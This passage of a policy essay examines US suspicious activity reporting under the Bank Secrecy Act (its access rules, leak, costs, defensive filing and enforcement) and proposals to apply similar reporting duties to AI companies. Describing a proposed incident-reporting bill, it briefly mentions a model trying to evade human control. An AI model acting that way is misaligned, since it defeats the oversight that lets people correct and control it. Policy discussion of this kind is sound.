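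FinCEN gives selected federal, state and local agencies direct access to the database. Each agency signs an agreement with FinCEN on who may search, for what purposes, and how it will protect the results. A police force without direct access can ask FinCEN or another authorized agency to run a search for it. Users include police, prosecutors, bank regulators and national security agencies.

| Access to BSA data | Latest official count | Fiscal year |
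|---|---|---|
| Agencies with access to the search tool | 464 | 2025 |
| Authorized users | Over 12,000 | 2024 |
| Searches with FinCEN's search tool | Over 2.52 million | 2025 |
| Searches through federal agencies' integrated access | Over 61.38 million | 2025 |

The number of users comes from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and the other figures from the 2025 edition. About 96 percent of the searches ran through the integrated access that certain federal agencies have, and the rest used FinCEN's own tool, BSA Search. The totals cover all BSA data, so they do not show how often anyone looked for a SAR. The IRS's criminal investigators do publish a breakdown. Their *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports more than 3.9 million searches, including 2.2 million of SARs.

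An authorized user can search the database without a warrant, a subpoena or a judge's approval. A law enforcement agency can also get the documents behind a SAR without any of these. The bank keeps the documents, but the rule treats them as filed with the SAR, and the bank must provide them on request. The tax investigator in the landscaper's case can therefore get the five deposit slips by asking. The investigator would ordinarily need a subpoena or other legal process to see the man's mortgage file, or his account at a bank that never reported him.

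In many parts of the country, federal prosecutors and agents meet with state and local police in SAR review teams, which regularly go through new SARs from their area and decide which ones to pursue. A SAR can therefore start a case about someone no agency had heard of.

The database holds only what institutions have reported. To find other accounts, investigators can use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets them ask financial institutions about a person through FinCEN. The investigating agency must reasonably suspect the person of money laundering or terrorism, based on credible evidence. FinCEN then sends the name to thousands of institutions, which normally have two weeks to check their records and report any match. To get the records behind a match, the agency must use a subpoena or similar process.

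In fiscal year 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 people and organizations, according to FinCEN. All but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. The 13,887 participating institutions returned 64,259 matches, about nine per subject.

### The FinCEN Files

The worst known failure of SAR confidentiality came from inside FinCEN. On September 20, 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing stories based on 2,657 leaked documents, including 2,121 SARs. The documents described more than 200,000 transactions between 1999 and 2017, worth over $2 trillion. About 400 journalists in 88 countries had worked on the documents.

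Although the leak was a very large breach, it included less than 0.02 percent of the SARs filed in those years. It was not a typical sample, because officials had gathered some of the records for congressional investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

The source, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, was a senior adviser at FinCEN. Prosecutors had charged her over earlier articles in October 2018, almost two years before the FinCEN Files appeared. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, the complaint accused her of sending SARs to a reporter through an encrypted app and of searching FinCEN's records at the reporter's request. About a dozen articles drew on the SARs, which concerned people under investigation by the special counsel, including Paul Manafort, who had run Donald Trump's campaign. The complaint also alleged that an associate director who supervised Edwards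 was a co-conspirator, but according to a later article by the firm, prosecutors had not charged that person. Edwards pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2020, and a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in June 2021.

FinCEN referred the 2020 publication to the Justice Department and the Treasury's inspector general, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Statement Regarding Publication of Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs)*. Edwards considered herself a whistleblower. The stories, which were of obvious public interest, reported that large banks had continued to move money for clients they had themselves reported as suspicious. The secrecy rule protects investigations, but it makes no exception for disclosures of this kind, so it can also hide a failure to investigate.

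### The objection to searches without a warrant

Privacy advocates object that the database gives the government a way around the Fourth Amendment. Police normally have to persuade a judge that they have probable cause before they can search a person's private papers. A database user needs only an official purpose, and can look up someone whom nobody has accused of a crime. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, and innocent subjects cannot correct what the bank wrote about them.

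In response, the government cites *Miller*, under which customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone's location history even though the phone company held it, but the majority said it was leaving *Miller* in place. The government also argues on practical grounds that a SAR is only a lead, that access is limited to authorized users with official duties, and that the secrecy rule protects the customer too, by keeping an unproven suspicion from employers, neighbors and the press.

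The legal answer is strong as long as *Miller* stands, but in practice the answer depends on how well agencies control their own users. Edwards, for example, was an authorized user who ran searches for a reporter.

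## What the reports yield, and proposals to apply the design to AI companies

The loss of privacy from FinCEN's database is easier to justify if the reports in it help to solve crimes. The number filed each year has grown greatly since 1996, when banks filed roughly 62,000 SARs in the nine months that the duty applied. Banks' annual filings rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). FinCEN counted 4.3 million SARs from all types of filer in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Some of the growth comes from industries that FinCEN added to the filing requirement after 1996.

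### How often investigators use the reports

The best independent evidence of how much investigators and prosecutors use the reports is a survey in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). GAO sent questions to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and about 57 percent replied. It estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 used BSA reports in that work. The figure for those who worked on prosecutions was 44 percent, but this may be an underestimate because SARs are secret, and a prosecutor often receives a suspect's bank records without learning that a SAR led to them.

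Among those who used the reports to start investigations, 93 percent found relevant ones at least occasionally, which is a fairly low bar. These figures cover all BSA reports, including cash reports, and come from people describing their own work. They provide little information about local police, few of whom ask for searches of the database.

In fiscal year 2025, nearly 80 percent of IRS criminal investigations had a main subject who appeared in a SAR, and 11.7 percent began with a BSA filing, according to figures from the investigators' case files (IRS 2026). FinCEN adds that a SAR prompted 89.3 percent of the investigations that began with a BSA filing, so about one in ten IRS criminal investigations started with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants to curb the BSA, mistakenly attributed the whole 11.7 percent to SARs. It also noted that the share of cases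 beginning with BSA filings had fallen for four years in a row, and concluded that the reports were losing value. They may be, but the share would also fall if the IRS were getting more leads from other sources.

The 80 percent figure doesn't show that SARs changed the outcome of those cases. Sometimes the investigation comes first, and the bank files a SAR because a subpoena alerted it to the customer. The IRS also reports a 98 percent conviction rate for cases with BSA filings, but gives no rate for cases without them.

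FinCEN's own survey of people who search the database is weaker evidence. About 1,400 users completed it in fiscal year 2025, and 86 percent of them said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful, since people who find the database helpful may be more likely to answer.

Banks see much less interest in their reports. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* draws on a 2018 survey of 19 members of a trade group for large banks. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, the median bank received a follow-up on 4 percent of its SARs.

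The 4 percent figure understates how often investigators use SARs, because a bank can count only the inquiries that reach it. After filing a SAR, a bank typically "hears nothing more," according to the American Bankers Association. If an investigator reads the SAR and then subpoenas a different bank, the bank that filed it has no inquiry to count. FinCEN can see whether an agency with direct access has opened a report, and by December 2019 law enforcement had viewed at least 60 percent of all SARs. That share overstates how many were useful, because an investigator may open a SAR and find nothing of interest.

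| Measure | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| GAO survey, 2015–2018: used BSA reports | 72% | Investigators |
| IRS, 2025: main subject appears in a SAR | Nearly 80% | Investigations |
| IRS, 2025: began with a BSA filing | 11.7% | Investigations |
| FinCEN, 2019: opened by law enforcement | At least 60% | SARs |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017: drew an inquiry to the bank | 4% (median bank) | SARs |

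The high and low figures seem to conflict mainly because some are shares of investigations and others are shares of reports. FBI data that FinCEN published for fiscal year 2025 include both. In the bureau's program on complex financial crime, 38.8 percent of active investigations had a link to a SAR or a cash report, as did 47.6 percent in its program on organized drug crime. But only about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, named subjects of these and three other major FBI programs. The true share of useful reports is higher, because other agencies also use SARs and a SAR may become useful years later. Still, SARs can turn up in a large share of investigations even if most SARs never contribute to one.

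The database is useful to investigators because a search for a suspect's name often finds something. People concerned about cost or privacy will care more about the millions of reports that nobody follows up. Reports seem more likely to be read when a person has judged them worth filing. A dollar threshold triggers cash reports, and police accessed only about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 through 2023, according to GAO figures in Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

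Nobody knows how many convictions depended on a SAR. The 2020 reform law requires the Justice Department to report on its use of the data, but GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement was giving FinCEN little information about the use or impact of SARs (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). In 2024, GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track the results of federal efforts against illicit finance.

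### What the reports cost

GAO also examined the 2018 costs of 11 banks and credit unions. The average cost of a SAR, excluding software, ranged from about $300 at one bank to about $18,000 at another. The cheapest SARs mostly concerned structuring, like the landscaper's, and took less than two hours each. The most expensive came from a small bank that filed only two SARs that year and spent around 80 hours on each. Both concerned possible fraud involving older customers.

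The average cost per SAR, weighted by the number each bank filed, was about $800. At that rate, 4.8 million SARs a year would cost $3.8 billion. This estimate is rough because GAO did not choose the banks to represent the industry, and two very large ones filed 97 percent of the sample's SARs.

Banks spend most of their SAR compliance money deciding whether to file. Monitoring and investigation made up about 83 percent of the cost, and completing and filing the form only about 7 percent. One community bank reviewed some 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. Raising the thresholds would therefore reduce costs less than it would reduce filings. FinCEN estimated that doubling the SAR threshold would have cut the number of SARs by 21 percent in 2018, but banks would still have had to review many of the same alerts.

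The same issue explains why estimates of the hours needed per SAR differ. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, put the average at 21.41, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The institute (2024) divided the total hours worked by each bank's SAR staff by the number of SARs the bank filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR. FinCEN's estimate leaves out much of that work. The higher figure is closer to the time a large bank spends per SAR, though it comes from a group that wants the reporting duty reduced.

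### Why banks file too many reports

Defensive filing means reporting doubtful cases mainly to avoid a penalty for not reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how it can backfire. In his model, a bank monitors transactions but is never certain which ones are laundering, and it cannot prove to the government how strong its suspicions are. The government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

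In a simplified version, writing a report costs the bank *c*, the bank expects a fine of *F* if it fails to report laundering, and the chance that a given transaction is laundering is *p*. The bank reports when *pF* is greater than *c*, which means when *p* is greater than *c/F*. If a report costs $1,000 and the expected fine is $20,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 5 percent chance of being laundering. If the expected fine rises to $1 million, it reports any transaction with more than a 0.1 percent chance.

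Suppose the bank has 100 transactions that are each 50 percent likely to be laundering and 9,900 that are each 0.5 percent likely. Under the lower fine it reports the first 100, about 50 of which are laundering. Under the higher fine it reports all 10,000, about 100 of which are laundering. The government then has twice as many real cases in its files. But if it can investigate only 100 reports and cannot tell the strong ones from the weak ones, it will find about one case of laundering instead of 50.

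Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Fines cannot fall too far, because a bank that risks nothing has little reason to monitor its customers. A fee would also discourage some useful reports, perhaps especially from small banks.

The model fits some uses of SARs better than others. Weak reports are a problem for review teams that read new SARs in search of cases. They matter less to an investigator who already has a suspect and searches for the name. SARs contain written explanations, which help readers and software rank them. The FBI told GAO that it screens every BSA report electronically. Even so, each needless SAR leaves a record about an innocent customer in the database.

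The frequency of defensive filing is hard to measure because a defensive SAR looks much like a sincere one. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in 2018 on behalf of large banks, said that authorities followed up on fewer than 10 percent of SARs. It also said that "the draconian consequences of missteps," together with the cost of compliance, were driving banks out of regions and businesses that regulators consider high-risk. Harsh penalties also give banks a reason to file defensively, but the low follow-up rate doesn't prove that they do, because the police may lack the staff to pursue good leads.

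### What regulators punish

In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, a record for a bank. Wheeler (2026), in *Regulating tech companies like banks*, explains that the bank had not designed or staffed its anti-money laundering program for the risks it faced. For example, it failed to monitor Zelle and Venmo payments that showed signs of human trafficking. FinCEN fined the bank for running a system that could be expected to miss many criminals, rather than for missing a single one.

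Such penalties are rare. FinCEN issued three in fiscal year 2025, and TD Bank's made up nearly all of the total dollar amount. But lesser criticism is common. Regulators cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised for BSA violations each year from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO, though few of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall program. A bank cannot know in advance whether an examiner will see a missing SAR as an isolated mistake or as a sign of something worse, so filing is safer.

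FinCEN proposed a rule in April 2026 that would reduce this pressure. Banks could move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN says that once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions over how the bank ran it only for the most serious failings, and only after consulting FinCEN. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule that distinguishes "significant or systemic" failures from isolated or technical ones. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals on October 26, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final version since.

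In terms of Takáts's model, the rule would lower the fine a bank expects for a single missed report, which should lead it to file fewer doubtful ones. It would not raise the bank's cost of filing needless reports. The main risk is that some banks would treat the leniency as permission to monitor less. Regulators could still punish serious misconduct, as FinCEN did in August 2026 when it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations.

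### Proposals for AI companies

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behavior by their models. The companies also have no legal duty to report users who seem to be planning a crime, apart from narrow duties such as the one covering child sexual abuse material. Several writers have looked to banking for a solution. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

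Wheeler, a crime analyst, would adopt the most from the BSA. Under his proposal, AI companies would have to identify customers who use their models on a large scale through software, monitor for specified kinds of misuse such as fraud and malware, and report suspicious usage to a central agency. Examiners would test the monitoring, and the government would fine companies with inadequate programs even if nobody had been harmed. He argues that a rule on monitoring use is feasible, whereas nobody knows how to write one for safe training. Some companies already monitor for misuse and report it voluntarily. In 2025 Anthropic banned a criminal who had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, and shared technical details with the authorities.

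Nobody would monitor a person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Wheeler replies that most of the strongest downloadable models need a hosting company, but he concedes that American rules would apply only to American hosts. He also acknowledges that banks file defensive SARs that nobody reads.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside researchers should have access to data on how people use AI systems and how the systems respond. Academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. The paper compares this to SARs because companies would have to share information, the law would protect participants from lawsuits, and misuse would carry penalties. The comparison is loose because a bank reports particular suspicions to one government agency in secret, whereas this plan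 would give outsiders regular access to data even when no one suspected anything.

A third idea followed a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reviewed the posts, but the company saw no credible, imminent threat and did not tell the police. Some commentators then suggested that AI companies report such cases to an independent body, whose threat-assessment experts would decide what to pass on. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, likens this to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which screens banks' reports before sending any to the police. FinCEN, by contrast, lets many police agencies search SARs directly. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, proposes a similar body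 for the United States but bases it on the law for reporting child sexual abuse material.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on June 25, 2026, is about models rather than users. Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model trying to evade human control, the theft of a model, or the discovery that a model could help people make biological weapons. A report could still identify a user, because it would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor." Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $2 million, and every further day would count as a separate offense.

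The bill's text does not mention SARs, and its protections work differently. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a danger. The safe harbor is partial because the developer would remain liable for the incident if others could prove the case independently. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, but the bill does not ban tipping off, so a developer could tell anyone that it had filed one. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee with a single Republican sponsor.

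### Objections to reporting users

Diab opposes a legal duty to report violent threats because chats are much harder to judge than payments. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels, play violent games with them and vent their anger. Judging whether someone is dangerous requires facts such as psychiatric history and access to weapons, which the company rarely knows. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew far more about the shooter than OpenAI did. A company facing fines for missed threats would report ambiguous cases, much like the bank in Takáts's model.

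Van Dort answers that experts would screen the reports before the police acted on them. This would prevent some needless police visits, but, as Diab points out, the experts would still be working from fragments of conversation. Diab's objection is strong for violent threats but weaker for some of the misuse that concerns Wheeler, because a chat in which someone builds malware and directs an attack with it can itself be good evidence of a crime.

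Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots if anything they write could lead to a police report. That could deter some people in distress from seeking help. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) suggests limits that would reduce the problem if users knew about them and trusted them: automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would delete data after a set period, and police could not use the data to pursue other crimes.

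The Fourth Amendment may be a more serious obstacle in the United States, because Wheeler's plan would require companies to search. The amendment restricts searches by the government, but a private company can count as the government's agent if the government makes it search. Online services must report the child sexual abuse material they find, but they don't have to look for it, and appeals courts have upheld the law partly for that reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit said that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

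Banks must monitor their customers too, but under *Miller* customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records. De Mello Barreto doubts that courts would treat chats the same way, because chats can reveal intimate thoughts and the Supreme Court gave phone location data more protection in *Carpenter*. A duty only to report would be safer in court, but a company could then avoid having anything to report by not monitoring. The BSA prevents this by requiring banks to run monitoring programs, and that requirement would be the hardest part of the regime to defend if Congress applied it to private conversations.
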